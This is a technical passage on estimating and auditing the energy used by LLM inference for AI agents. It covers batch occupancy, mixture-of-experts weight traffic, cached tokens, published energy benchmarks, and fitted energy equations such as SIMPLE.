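Aun and colleagues prove that no formula based on the request alone can match the true cost of batched serving. Their theorem is about billing, and it shows that if occupancy varies, no meter can have all three properties that a customer or seller might want. An additive meter's reading for a workload is the sum of its readings for the individual requests. An independent meter gives a request the same reading whatever else the server is doing. An exactly cost-reflective meter gives a total proportional to the resources used, at a rate fixed in advance.

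The proof compares two workloads. Take n identical requests, each of which writes T tokens, and ignore the growth of the context during writing. If the server decodes them together, every step reads the weights once and n caches:

traffic when served together = T × (W + nK)

If it serves them one after another, it reads the weights again for every request:

traffic when served separately = nT × (W + K)

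The second total is larger by (n − 1)TW. An independent meter gives each request the same reading in both workloads, so if it is also additive, it gives both workloads the same total. An exactly cost-reflective meter must give the second workload a larger total, so no meter can have all three properties. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B serves seven requests with 68,000 tokens of context each, the server reads 78 GB to write one token for every request together and 174 GB to write the same tokens separately.

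A company that sells tokens at a fixed price gives up exactness and bears the risk that its servers run half empty. An inspector has an easier choice because the answer can wait until the end of the week. The inspector can give up independence instead and use the occupancy that the server recorded. The theorem therefore rules out an exact table of joules per token but allows an accurate prediction that takes occupancy as an input.

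### Tests with recorded occupancy

Aun and colleagues tested their approach on three NVIDIA RTX 5000 Ada cards, workstation chips with 32 GB of memory each. They first calculated, rather than measured, how much the energy of an output token could vary, using the model's dimensions and the card's specifications. For Llama-3.1-8B with eight-bit weights and a 2,048-token context, the energy fell by a factor of 22.5 as the number of requests processed together rose from one to 70. Under other assumptions about memory, precision and context, the factor ranged from about 10 to 48.

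Next they fitted an energy model to runs at controlled occupancies and applied it unchanged to eight runs of more realistic traffic. With the recorded occupancy, the prediction for Llama-3.1-8B stayed within 9% of the card's energy reading, at average occupancies from 1.4 to 27.1. With a fixed occupancy of 32, it was up to 70.5% too low. In the worst case, an inspector who assumed 32 would find that the chip had used 3.4 times the predicted energy and might wrongly suspect a large hidden job. For gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, the error reached 26% even with the recorded occupancy.

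The test was small, with only two models and runs of 150 seconds each, and the readings covered the cards but not the rest of the server. Still, the large gap between the two methods is unlikely to be due to chance, because the memory-traffic formula predicts it.

Fitting a rate for each model to the server's usual traffic avoids the need to record occupancy, but it charges customers less evenly when the load changes. In the team's simulation, which was calibrated on the cards, the most overcharged customer paid at most 1.19 times as much per unit of chip time as the most undercharged at the usual load. At lower or higher loads, the ratio rose to between 1.48 and 1.66, while recording occupancy kept it at 1.08 or below.

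The operator's own software records the occupancy, though, and a dishonest operator has a reason to understate it. At a context of 2,000 tokens, reporting batches of 16 instead of 64 would raise the predicted traffic per token of Llama-3.1-8B about 2.5-fold, and the operator could hide undeclared work in the difference. The timestamps in the agents' log allow a partial check. If the log covers every request on the server, the inspector can count how many calls overlapped at a given moment and compare the count with the reported occupancy. A dishonest operator would then have to falsify both records consistently.

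### Sharing a batch with other customers

A log may cover one company's agents on a server that also handles other customers' requests. The inspector then needs the agents' share of the measured energy. The Shapley value is one standard for dividing the energy fairly. A request's Shapley value is the extra energy it adds when it joins a group of requests, averaged over all the orders in which the requests could join.

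Splitting energy by token count gives results far from the Shapley values. In *JouleShare*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these values directly by running all 255 non-empty subsets of eight-request groups. Compared with the measured values, a split by tokens assigned roughly a quarter of the energy to the wrong requests. In a later example from the same researchers, a request with 4,157 input tokens and 124 output tokens received 356 joules under a token-based split, while its Shapley value was 127 joules.

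A simple alternative, based on the two-part formula for a step, assigns each request an equal share of the step's shared energy plus the energy that its own work added. For batches whose requests all start together, Luo and colleagues report errors of 0.4–4.3% for this rule and 13–61% for splitting by tokens. Applying the rule requires knowing which requests took part in each step, and an orchestration log doesn't record that.

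### Mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, the active parameters determine the arithmetic per token, but not how much weight data a batch reads. Different tokens use different experts, so a chip that decodes several requests together has to read the weights of every expert that any of them uses.

In gpt-oss-20b, each token uses four of 32 experts in each layer. If the choices were random and independent, a given expert would go unused by one request with probability 28/32 and by all n requests with probability (28/32)ⁿ. Aun and colleagues use this to estimate the weights read per step:

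W(n) = 2.94 + 8.83 × [1 − (1 − 4/32)ⁿ] GB

The first number covers the weights that every token uses, and the second covers all the experts.

| Requests decoded together | Weights read per step, GB | GB per request | GB per request if all chose the same experts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 11.8 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The traffic the team measured rose from 4.1 GB with one request to 13.2 GB with 64, and the formula fit the measurements to within 19%. Batching still reduces the traffic per request, so the metering theorem applies here too, but the reduction is smaller than for a dense model. The growth in traffic also explains the 26% error, because the frozen energy model assumed a constant weight read, which was too high when the server was handling barely more than one request at a time.

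Energy readings from H100s agree with the traffic estimate. Luo and colleagues report that increasing the batch from one request to eight raised the shared energy of a step from 1.3 to 2.4 joules for gpt-oss-20b and from 2.5 to 5.9 joules for Qwen3-30B-A3B. For the dense Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by only 4%.

Energy estimates that count only the active weights can therefore be far too low. *The 1/W Law* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that Qwen3-235B-A22B produces about five times as many tokens per joule as Llama-3.1-70B. It assumes that each step reads only the 22 billion active parameters, and calls the result an upper bound because it leaves out the time needed to send tokens to the experts. But the calculation uses a batch of 24 requests. Each token uses eight of the 128 experts in a layer, so if the experts were chosen at random, the batch would need about 79% of them. The chips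 would then read more weight data per step than for Llama-3.1-70B, and the advantage could disappear.

Software can have the opposite effect. In tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues, the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B used 9.2 times as much energy per token as Llama-3.2-1B, which has a similar number of active parameters, when serving one short request. In a batch of 16 with longer prompts, it used only 1.6 times as much. They suggest that routing tokens and running many small operations adds a large energy overhead per token until a batch spreads it out. They ran the models with a standard research library, which runs each expert as a separate multiplication. An inspector should therefore calibrate on the operator's serving software.

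### The cost of a cached token

A cached token skips prefill, but the chip still has to read its keys and values at every decode step. Let α be the cost of prefilling one token, μ the cost of reading its cache entry once, and T the number of output tokens. A fresh token costs α + μT and a cached one costs μT, so

cost of a cached token relative to a fresh one = μT / (α + μT)

Aun and colleagues derived a ratio of 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B and 420 output tokens. When they compared runs with and without the cache on their cards, they measured 0.58. Occupancy doesn't appear in the formula because requests don't share these reads.

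The ratio depends heavily on the length of the answer. The two values imply that prefilling a token takes as much energy as reading its cache entry about 235 or 300 times. In a call that writes 50 tokens, a cached token would take only 14–18% as much energy as a fresh one, compared with 87–89% in a call that writes 2,000. Agents often write short commands, so caching should save them more energy than a ratio of 0.58 would.

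When contexts are long, caching saves more than the formula gives, because the formula leaves out attention during prefill. Reprocessing the 63,000 cached tokens in the worked call would take about 30 billion FLOPs per token, more than twice the weight arithmetic alone. If attention runs about as efficiently as the rest, a cached token in that call takes roughly a third as much chip time as a fresh one. The derived ratio compares chip time rather than energy, and a second of prefill tends to use more energy than a second of decode. Vellaisamy and colleagues recorded 559 watts for Llama-3.1-8B when requests consisted almost entirely of prefill and 273 watts when the model wrote 128 tokens per request.

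Prices are a poor guide to the energy that cached tokens use. Aun's team cites cache rates of 5–10% of the normal input price. At these rates, the price of output covers part of the cost of cached tokens. Using such prices as energy weights would undercount cached tokens in most calls. Luo and colleagues found that caching reduced total energy by 5–25% in four groups of eight requests with shared beginnings.

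### Fixed and marginal energy of a request

Vellaisamy and colleagues also divide the energy of a request into a part that doesn't depend on the length of the output and a part that grows with it:

energy of a batch = fixed energy + output tokens per request × energy per step

The fixed energy covers prefill and starting generation. For 16 requests to Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, with 512-token prompts, the estimated energy was 84 joules for the whole batch plus 0.60 joules for each token written. A longer answer spreads the fixed energy over more tokens, so the energy per token can fall while the total rises. With 16 requests to Llama-3.2-1B and 4,096-token prompts, going from 10 to 512 output tokens cut the energy per token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules but raised the total from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules.

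A straight-line fit is least accurate for short answers. At 10 output tokens, the fitted values for four configurations ranged from 28% too low to 39% too high, while at 512 tokens all were within 0.5%. The errors at 10 tokens matter for agents that make thousands of short calls.

The line also fails for very long answers, because the cache grows as the model writes. For Llama-3.1-8B in batches of 16, the average energy per output token rose 4.3-fold, from 0.55 joules with 128-token answers to 2.36 joules with 8,192-token answers. The formula W/n + K predicts a rise of only about 1.5-fold. Inefficient software probably explains much of the difference, because these runs used a basic implementation of attention. Switching another model to FlashAttention-2 reduced its energy per token by 13–52%, with the largest saving at the largest batch and longest context tested.

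A chip with a model loaded draws power even when it computes nothing, so part of a request's energy is not spent on computation. Vellaisamy's team estimated this part by multiplying the floor power by the duration of each request. The median was 52% of the measured energy, and 79% for single requests with short prompts and answers.

### Power and the number of requests

Liang, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-to-Grid*, propose changing the batch size to regulate how much power a data center draws. They fitted an S-shaped curve of power against the logarithm of the batch size, using measurements of five models on H100s. Chen and colleagues chose parameters for a single H100:

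power in watts = 300 + 300 / (1 + e^(4.2 − log₂ n))

The curve gives a power draw of about 304 watts for one request, 450 for 18 and 583 for 128. Between one request and 128, the chip's power draw nearly doubles while the number of tokens written per step rises 128-fold, so the energy per token falls.

The low end of the curve is uncertain. Luo's team measured 2.66 joules for a step with one request, which over 6.7 milliseconds is about 400 watts. Liang and colleagues also found that larger models draw more power and that their power levels off at smaller batch sizes, so one curve can't fit every model.

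When batches are large, an inspector can't work out the batch size from a power reading. Power rises by only 15 watts, or less than 3%, between 128 and 512 requests, so a meter error of a few percent could hide a fourfold difference in batch size.

Chen's team combined the curve with the limit that memory places on the batch. They calculated that eight H100s running Llama-3.1-70B can hold 256 conversations of about 4,000 tokens but only 16 of about 64,000. Tokens per joule roughly halve each time the context doubles. Each chip would draw 593 watts with the short conversations and 435 watts with the long ones, so a server full of long agent conversations can draw about a quarter less power while using about 12 times as much energy per generated token. The calculation assumes full memory and leaves out prefill. It also appears to divide the output of eight chips by the power of one, so only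 the ratios between its tokens-per-joule figures are usable.

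## Laboratory measurements of energy per token

A benchmark runs a real model under a known load and measures how much energy the chips use, usually in joules per output token. For models of about 30 billion parameters, values published in 2026 range from 0.15 to 58 joules, mostly because they were measured under different conditions. An inspector who multiplies one of these values by the token counts in a log could therefore get a very inaccurate estimate. The Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) similarly warns data center operators that the same cluster can produce very different amounts of output depending on how they configure and use it.

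### How a benchmark obtains the number

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, describe the procedure step by step. They run an open model with vLLM on data center chips and choose a set of requests that represents one task, such as chat. They send all the requests at once. The server admits as many as its configured maximum allows and starts a waiting request whenever another finishes, so the batch stays full until the queue runs out. They call this period the steady state. They exclude the beginning and end of the run, when the batch is partly empty and each token costs more. A software library called Zeus reads the energy from the chips' own sensors, and two formulas give the results:

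energy per token = steady-state energy ÷ output tokens written in the steady state

energy per request = energy per token × average output tokens per request

The divisor includes only output tokens, but the energy includes prefill because new requests keep entering the batch. A value measured with short prompts therefore includes little prefill energy and is too low for requests with long fresh inputs.

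Measurement details differ between benchmarks. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses the server's token counters to find the period when the model was working, and reports energy per attempted problem. Its token counts include reasoning tokens. Its main figures leave out power-supply losses, cooling and, on ordinary servers, host processors and memory.

Some estimates multiply running time by the chip's thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most it can draw for long periods, instead of by measured power. Chung and colleagues compared such estimates with their own measurements and found the estimates nearly always too high, by a factor of 4.1 in the worst case. An inspector who used TDP to set the upper edge of the prediction band could set it too high to detect a large hidden job.

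### Conversation and problem solving

In January 2026 the same group published a much larger study, *Where Do the Joules Go?*. Chung and colleagues measured 46 models on seven tasks in 1,858 configurations, using H100s and the newer B200s. Some models generate images or video. The language tasks were conversation, code completion and problem solving, in which models reason through graduate-level science questions.

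On B200s, with each model at its most efficient setting, a conversation response averaged 717 output tokens and 184 joules. A problem-solving response averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules. Problem-solving responses had about ten times the tokens but used 25 times the energy, or roughly two and a half times as much energy per token.

Qwen 3 32B can answer with or without reasoning, so the two can be compared within one model. On a single B200, conversation used 0.151 joules per token with a batch of 512 and 0.209 with a batch of 128. Problem solving used 0.312 joules per token with a batch of 128, the largest it could run. The smaller batch raised the energy per token by 38%, and the longer responses raised it by another 49%.

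The model's dimensions explain that limit. Each token of context takes up 262,144 bytes of KV cache, so a request halfway through an average 7,035-token answer from this model holds about 0.9 GB. A batch of 128 such requests needs about 118 GB and the weights need another 66 GB, which together is more than the chip's 180 GB. Conversations average only 627 output tokens, so 512 of them, also halfway through, need about 42 GB of cache, not counting their prompts.

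Reasoning has little effect on the energy per token when a request runs alone, because reading the model's weights then uses most of the energy. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B math problems one at a time, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning increased the number of output tokens by 21% on one set of problems and 75% on another, but the energy per token changed by less than 1%.

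Estimates for agents that read screenshots or recordings need separate values for energy per token. Chung and colleagues found that requests with images used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as text requests, and requests with video used 1.3 to 15 times as much. This is partly because the server's main processor has to prepare the images, and if it is too slow, the AI chip runs batches that aren't full.

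### Prefill and decode measured separately

*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the energy between prefill and decode. It records the power of the AI chips, main processors, memory and whole server, and labels each sample with the phase that was active at the time. Adding up the samples for each phase gives its total energy. This works well if all requests in a batch start together, but servers can also prefill one request while decoding others, and a power sample taken then covers both phases.

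Measuring prefill separately matters when comparing serving software. On a server with four H100s, vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM used about three times as much energy in prefill as DeepSpeed and Transformers, but 25–40% less energy per token than Transformers. The software that uses the least energy could therefore differ between logs with long fresh inputs and logs with long answers.

Niu and colleagues also varied the model and the load:

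- **Model size.** Going from 1 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3 family raised the energy per token 7.3-fold. Niu and colleagues call this growth "super-linear", but it is far less than proportional to the 70-fold increase in parameters. Someone who scaled up the 1-billion-parameter result in proportion would overestimate the larger model's energy almost tenfold.
- **Batch.** Increasing the batch from 32 to 256 cut the 70-billion-parameter model's energy per token by about 25%. Across all the models, the smallest and largest batches differed by a factor of two to three.
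- **Context.** Lengthening prompts from about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per token of the 70-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model's rose less.
- **Number format.** Storing the weights of Llama 3 405B in eight bits instead of 16 cut its energy per token by about 30% at every load tested.

These ratios are more useful than the absolute values. For the largest models, spread over 16 H100s, Niu and colleagues report roughly 40 to 60 joules per token. Chung and colleagues measured about 0.4 joules for an eight-bit version of Qwen 3 235B on four B200s. The gap is more than a hundredfold, which is too large to be explained by the Qwen model having only 22 billion active parameters. Niu and colleagues give a throughput of about 48 tokens per second for Llama 3 405B in its largest 16-bit batch. If that is the total for all requests, it is roughly what 16 H100s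 could achieve with one request, which would mean that batching barely increased throughput.

### Measured and provisioned energy

InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports two kinds of energy per token, measured and provisioned. According to SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token*, a reference page for the benchmark, measured values come from the chips' sensors and cover only the chips. Provisioned values are a facility's power budget, including power delivery and cooling, divided by the measured token rate. SemiAnalysis withholds a measured value if the sensor data are invalid or if it is unclear which components they cover.

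The test replays recorded sessions of coding agents. For GLM 5.3, a model with 744 billion parameters, the published throughput per provisioned megawatt corresponds to 0.12 joules per token on NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a system of 72 linked chips, and 0.22 joules on AMD's MI355X when each user receives 130 tokens per second. At 224 tokens per second per user, the values are 0.38 and 0.48 joules.

Dividing the throughput per chip by the throughput per megawatt gives 2.12 kilowatts per GB300 chip at every speed. The calculation assigns each chip a fixed share of the power budget, regardless of how much power the chip uses. SemiAnalysis describes this provisioned figure as a model of capacity, not measured power, so it can't be used to predict a meter reading.

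The kinds of token counted also differ. At 130 tokens per second each, the seven or so concurrent sessions listed for the MI355X could produce at most about 900 output tokens per second, but the listed throughput is 9,599 tokens per second per chip. That figure must therefore include input tokens, most of which come from the cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports medians of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens for the recorded requests. At that ratio, about one token in 320 is output, so 0.12 joules per token would mean about 40 joules per output token.

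InferenceX also has early results for Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's successor to these systems. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, report 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200 system on DeepSeek R1. In August 2026 NVIDIA reported up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 system on the agent sessions, with a different model. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed those results. NVIDIA's ratio applies at 160 tokens per second per user, and it depends on the speed chosen. In the GLM test, the GB300's throughput per megawatt fell by two-thirds between 130 and 224 tokens per second. A comparison at a speed that the older system can barely reach will therefore show a very large gain.

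### Agents on newer chips

Two studies from 2026 directly measured how much energy agents use. Luo and colleagues gave an agent 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The agent ran Qwen3.8-27B on a server with two RTX PRO 6000 chips, from the same Blackwell generation as the B200. The whole server used 58.4 joules per output token, or about 0.83 kilowatt-hours per task. When the same server handled 16 conversation requests per second, it used 0.92 joules per token, about 1/63 as much.

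Luo and colleagues suggest three causes: the agent ran alone, its context grew, and the server kept drawing power while tools ran. Their math problems also ran one at a time, but without tools or a long history, and used 29.8 joules per token. Running alone therefore accounts for a factor of about 32, and the other differences between the agent and the math problems account for a factor of about two.

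Waiting for tools probably explains little of that factor of two. The two chips together drew about 800 watts while the model was working and 150 watts while a tool ran. They averaged 785 watts, so they must have spent only a few percent of the time waiting. Longer contexts are the likelier cause, and the energy per model call tended to rise during a task.

Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, ran agents on the same kind of task with Qwen3.6-27B on a single B200. They read the chip's energy counter for every model call and subtracted idle power. A single agent used 57 kilojoules per task and wrote 15,400 tokens, or 3.7 joules per output token. HyperAgent, a multi-agent system, processed fewer tokens in total (1.59 million instead of 2.71 million) but used 122 kilojoules, because it wrote more than twice as many output tokens. Applying one rate to all tokens would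 therefore have wrongly ranked HyperAgent as using less energy than the single agent.

### The values side by side

The table gives joules per output token. The values for Qwen 3 32B come from Chung and colleagues, those for the Qwen3.6 models from Cho and colleagues, and those for Qwen3.8-27B from Luo and colleagues. The values for Qwen3-1.7B come from *Exstill* (2026). *Exstill* proposes a rival to NVIDIA's chip, so a high figure for NVIDIA's chip would favor its proposal, though it used vLLM as shipped.

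| Model and number format | Chips | Requests decoded together | Context | Chips only | Whole server |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 32B, 16-bit | 1 B200 | 512 | Conversation, 627 output tokens | 0.151 | – |
| Qwen 3 32B, 16-bit | 1 B200 | 128 | Conversation, 627 output tokens | 0.209 | – |
| Qwen 3 32B, 16-bit | 1 B200 | 128 | Problem solving, 7,035 output tokens | 0.312 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8-bit | 1 B300 | 16 | About 16,000 tokens, decode only | 0.347 | – |
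| Qwen3-1.7B, 8-bit | 1 B300 | 1 | About 16,000 tokens, decode only | 0.994 | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 8-bit | 1 B200 | 1 (implied) | Coding agent, 96% of input cached | 0.61, without idle power | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 8-bit | 1 B200 | 1 (implied) | Coding agent, 96% of input cached | 3.7, without idle power | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 16-bit | 2 RTX PRO 6000 | About 20 or more | Conversation, 16 requests per second | 0.54 | 0.92 |
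| Qwen3.8-27B, 16-bit | 2 RTX PRO 6000 | 1 | Math, about 10,500 output tokens | 17.5 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 16-bit | 2 RTX PRO 6000 | 1 | Coding agent | 32.6 | 58.4 |

Model size is a poor predictor of energy per token. Qwen3-1.7B has about a nineteenth as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but it used up to 6.6 times as much energy per token because it served one user with a long context.

The two agent measurements with 27-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of 16. Counting only the energy used by the chips reduces the factor to about nine. The remaining difference must come from the different chips, the number format, the subtraction of idle power and how the agents worked, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

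Even the batch size can be uncertain. Luo and colleagues report about 20 requests decoding in parallel at high load and a total of 1,494 tokens per second. A request running alone reached about 48 tokens per second, so that total would require at least 31 parallel requests, unless something made each request faster when it ran alongside others.

### Changing one condition at a time

Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. On Luo's server, the energy per token fell from 2.96 to 0.92 joules when the load rose from 1 to 16 conversation requests per second.

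**Number format.** Chung and colleagues compared eight-bit and 16-bit versions of several models. In batches of 8 to 16, the eight-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, with a median increase of 30%. In batches of 65 to 256, it used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, with a median decrease of 11%. Eight-bit models need extra operations to convert numbers, and small batches can't take advantage of the chip's faster eight-bit arithmetic. Reducing the energy estimate by a fixed percentage for eight-bit models would therefore be wrong for a lightly loaded server.

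**Chip generation.** At equal limits on the time per token, the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons. The median reduction was 35%, but results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The B200 did worst under tight time limits. For example, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, Qwen 3 30B A3B used less energy on two H100s with a batch of 128 than on one B200 with a batch of 64.

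The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that the H200 used 0.61 to 0.84 times as much energy per token as the H100 when small dense models generated 10-token answers. A newer chip can also reduce the energy of input and output tokens by different amounts. In Cho and colleagues' estimates for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an output token took 32% less energy on a B200 than on the much older A100, and a fresh input token took 79% less.

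**Number of chips.** Adding chips at the same batch size usually raises the energy per token, because the chips have to exchange data and each has less work to do. But a second chip can make room for a larger batch. One H100 could run GPT-OSS 120B with a batch of at most 64 requests, while two could run 2,048 requests together. The lowest energy per token with two chips was 68% below the lowest with one.

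**Power limit.** Operators can cap a chip's power. In Luo's math test, lowering the cap from 400 to 300 watts cut the speed by a factor of 3.1 and raised the server's energy per token by a factor of 2.5. At four conversation requests per second, the same change lowered the energy per token by 4%.

### Applying a benchmark value to an agent's log

The call in the worked example matches the median request to GitHub's Copilot coding agent in data cited by Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues. At the benchmark rates for Qwen 3 32B, the call's 247 output tokens would use 37 to 77 joules. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model a quarter of the size, the estimate from memory traffic was 470 to 580 joules for decode alone on an H100 with a batch of seven. The benchmark rates are too low for this call mainly because the benchmark requests have short contexts and run in large batches. The difference in chips is too small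 to explain the gap.

Adding a single rate for input tokens wouldn't solve the problem. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) measured calls to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on NVIDIA's GB10, a desktop chip, with contexts of up to 32,672 tokens. Without a cache, energy grew faster than context length, and the quadratic part of the fitted curve alone reached about 830 joules at the longest context. With a cache, the fitted energy rose by about 75 joules over the same range. The median input in AgentX is more than four times as long as the longest context tested.

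ML.ENERGY deliberately measures a full server, but a company's agents may keep its servers busy at some hours and leave them nearly empty at others. The steady-state value is therefore close to the lowest possible energy per token for that model and context, so it is more useful for setting the lower end of a prediction band than the upper end.

How long a chip sits idle depends on whether several users share it. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) runs one agent on a dedicated chip and attributes to it all the energy used during the task, including while tools run. On a shared server, the chip can process other users' requests while one agent waits for its tools, and the remaining idle energy is divided among the users.

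AgentX reproduces many of these conditions. It replays 393 sessions, keeping their original pattern of cache reuse and pausing for tools and sub-agents. It warms up the cache, then measures for an hour. In August 2026, however, Quilici and colleagues were still collecting its power data.

Outside researchers can't run these tests on proprietary models because they don't have the weights. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which they believe are similar in size. Even if the sizes match, the energy also depends on the number of active parameters, the number format and the serving software. An inspector would need the operator to run a benchmark on its own model and servers under supervision, at several batch sizes and context lengths.

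## Equations that predict energy, tested on measured data

A benchmark gives the energy per token for one set of conditions, but the calls in an agent's log vary widely in length. Several research groups have therefore fitted equations that predict a call's energy from its input and output lengths. They usually report accuracy as the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the prediction error relative to the measured value. Published errors range from under 2% to about 70%, and one equation has had errors at both ends of that range, depending on whether the researchers tested it on the model they had fitted it to.

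### Four forms of equation

The simplest equation is linear, with a fixed amount of energy for each input token and another for each output token. The fixed and marginal energies that Vellaisamy's team measured fit this pattern. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a linear equation for models that answer questions about images on small devices. A linear equation leaves out the extra energy needed to read the KV cache as it grows.

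Adding a term proportional to input length times output length accounts for part of that energy, because the chip reads the whole input's cache at every decode step. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) derived this form from how a model attends to a growing context. It leaves out both the cache entries that the output adds and the attention among input tokens, which grows with the square of the input length.

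*Energy Use of AI Inference* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2026) estimates a request's energy by dividing the server's power by the tokens it produces per second, then multiplying by the output length and the facility's PUE. If throughput is modeled as a product of the input and output lengths, each raised to a power, then energy has the same form. That form can't represent prefill and decode as separate amounts of energy that add up. Doubling the output length would multiply the predicted energy by the same factor whether the request is nearly all prefill or nearly all decode.

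Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SweetSpot*, derived a quadratic form by counting the operations and memory accesses in each phase. It includes the squares of both lengths as well as their product. In the later study that introduced the SIMPLE law, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted all four forms to the same measurements, separately for each of 13 models:

| Form | Energy of a request | Physical effect left out | MAPE |
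|---|---|---|---:|
| Linear | a T_in + b T_out | Growing cache, attention in prefill | 38% |
| With interaction | a T_in + b T_out + c T_in T_out | Cache added by the output, attention in prefill | 20% |
| Power law | a T_in^p × T_out^q | Separate costs of prefill and decode | 63% |
| Quadratic (SweetSpot) | a T_in + b T_out + c T_in T_out + e T_in² + f T_out² + g | None that depends on length alone | 1.8% |

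None of the four equations includes batch occupancy or the model's dimensions. Both affect the coefficients, so the coefficients hold only for one model under one load.

The errors also depend on the fitting method. The SweetSpot study reported an error of 31% for the interaction form on the same data. The later study gave more weight to requests with low energy per token, which reduces percentage errors, and got 20%. The 63% error applies only to the bare power law. Oviedo and colleagues fit throughput piecewise to benchmarks of each model, which should follow the data more closely.

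A single rate per output token predicts energy much less accurately than most of these equations. In the SweetSpot study, its average error was 130%, even with a separate rate for each model. Each model's energy per token varied about 33-fold between the most and least efficient combinations of input and output length. It was lowest for inputs of 64 tokens with outputs of 128 to 256, and highest for inputs of 4,096 tokens with outputs of 64, where the energy of a long prefill was spread over only a few output tokens.

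### The SIMPLE law

The SIMPLE law, published in November 2026, replaces the separate coefficients for each model with the model's dimensions. As before, d is the width, L the number of layers and R the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads:

energy in joules = θ₁ d² L T_in + θ₂ d L R (T_in T_out + T_out²/2) + (θ₀ + θ₃ d L) T_out

| Coefficient | Fitted value |
|---|---:|
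| θ₀ | −1.866 × 10⁻³ |
| θ₁ | 3.308 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| θ₂ | 1.041 × 10⁻⁹ |
| θ₃ | 2.020 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first term is the energy of prefill. Most of a layer's weights are in matrices whose size grows with d², so d²L is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the term is 0.018 joules per input token.

The second term is the energy used to read the KV cache. Each token adds 2dLR numbers to the cache, and the expression in parentheses is the number of cached tokens the chip reads over the whole answer. Grouped-query attention reduces R and therefore this term. With 512 input and 512 output tokens, a model shaped like Llama-3.1-8B would use 147 millijoules per output token if every query head had its own keys and values, and 57 millijoules if seven query heads shared each set.

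The third term is a constant energy per output token, 0.025 joules for Llama-3.1-8B. It covers the energy that doesn't depend on context length, including the request's share of reading the weights. That share is small here because the measurements used large batches. The negative θ₀ comes from the fit and has no physical meaning on its own.

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted the law to the SweetSpot data, which cover 13 dense models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the OPT, Llama, Gemma, Falcon, Qwen2 and Granite families. Each model ran in 16-bit precision on one H100 GPU, using NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software. The researchers tested seven input lengths and seven output lengths, each from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for 49 combinations. For each combination, the server processed 1,000 synthetic requests with a maximum batch size of 1,024. The researchers measured the GPU's power every half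 second and divided the total energy by the number of requests.

Although the settings were fixed, the number of requests in the batch probably varied. A Llama-3.1-8B request with 4,096 input and 4,096 output tokens uses up to 1.07 GB of cache, so an H100 with 80 GB can hold about 60 of them alongside the weights. When requests were longer, each reading of the weights therefore served fewer of them, which raised the energy per request, and the fit includes this increase in the effect of length.

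Load changes the energy per token by far more than the law's average error. SweetSpot measured a best efficiency of 18.8 tokens per joule for Falcon-RW 7B with 1,000 requests, but only 2.25 with 10. SIMPLE describes a busy server, so its energy prediction could be too low by a factor of eight on a nearly idle one.

### Predicting a model that was not in the data

Fitted to all 13 models at once, SIMPLE has an error of 12.0%. To test it on unseen models, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues left out one model at a time, fitted the law to the other 12 and predicted the one left out. The error rose only to 13.3%. They ran the same test on other equations:

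| Equation | Coefficients | MAPE, all models fitted | MAPE, unseen model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SIMPLE | 4 | 12.0% | 13.3% |
| Separate coefficient for each step of the calculation | 25 | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| SweetSpot with model dimensions added | 7 | 27.4% | 30.4% |
| *From Tokens to Watt-hours* | 6 | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Total FLOPs and memory operations | 2, plus a constant | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Linear, with model size | 5 | 41.4% | 45.0% |
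| SweetSpot | 6 | 62.7% | 69.4% |

SweetSpot's error rises from 1.8% to 69% because its equation has no term that describes the model. With one set of coefficients, it predicts the same energy for a model with 1 billion parameters as for one with 9 billion, so its error is 63% even on models used in the fit. The 1.8% comes from fitting six coefficients to a model's 49 measurements and testing on the same measurements, so it shows how well the equation fits known data. An operator who measures its own model thoroughly could use SweetSpot, but an inspector with no measurements of the model would need something like SIMPLE.

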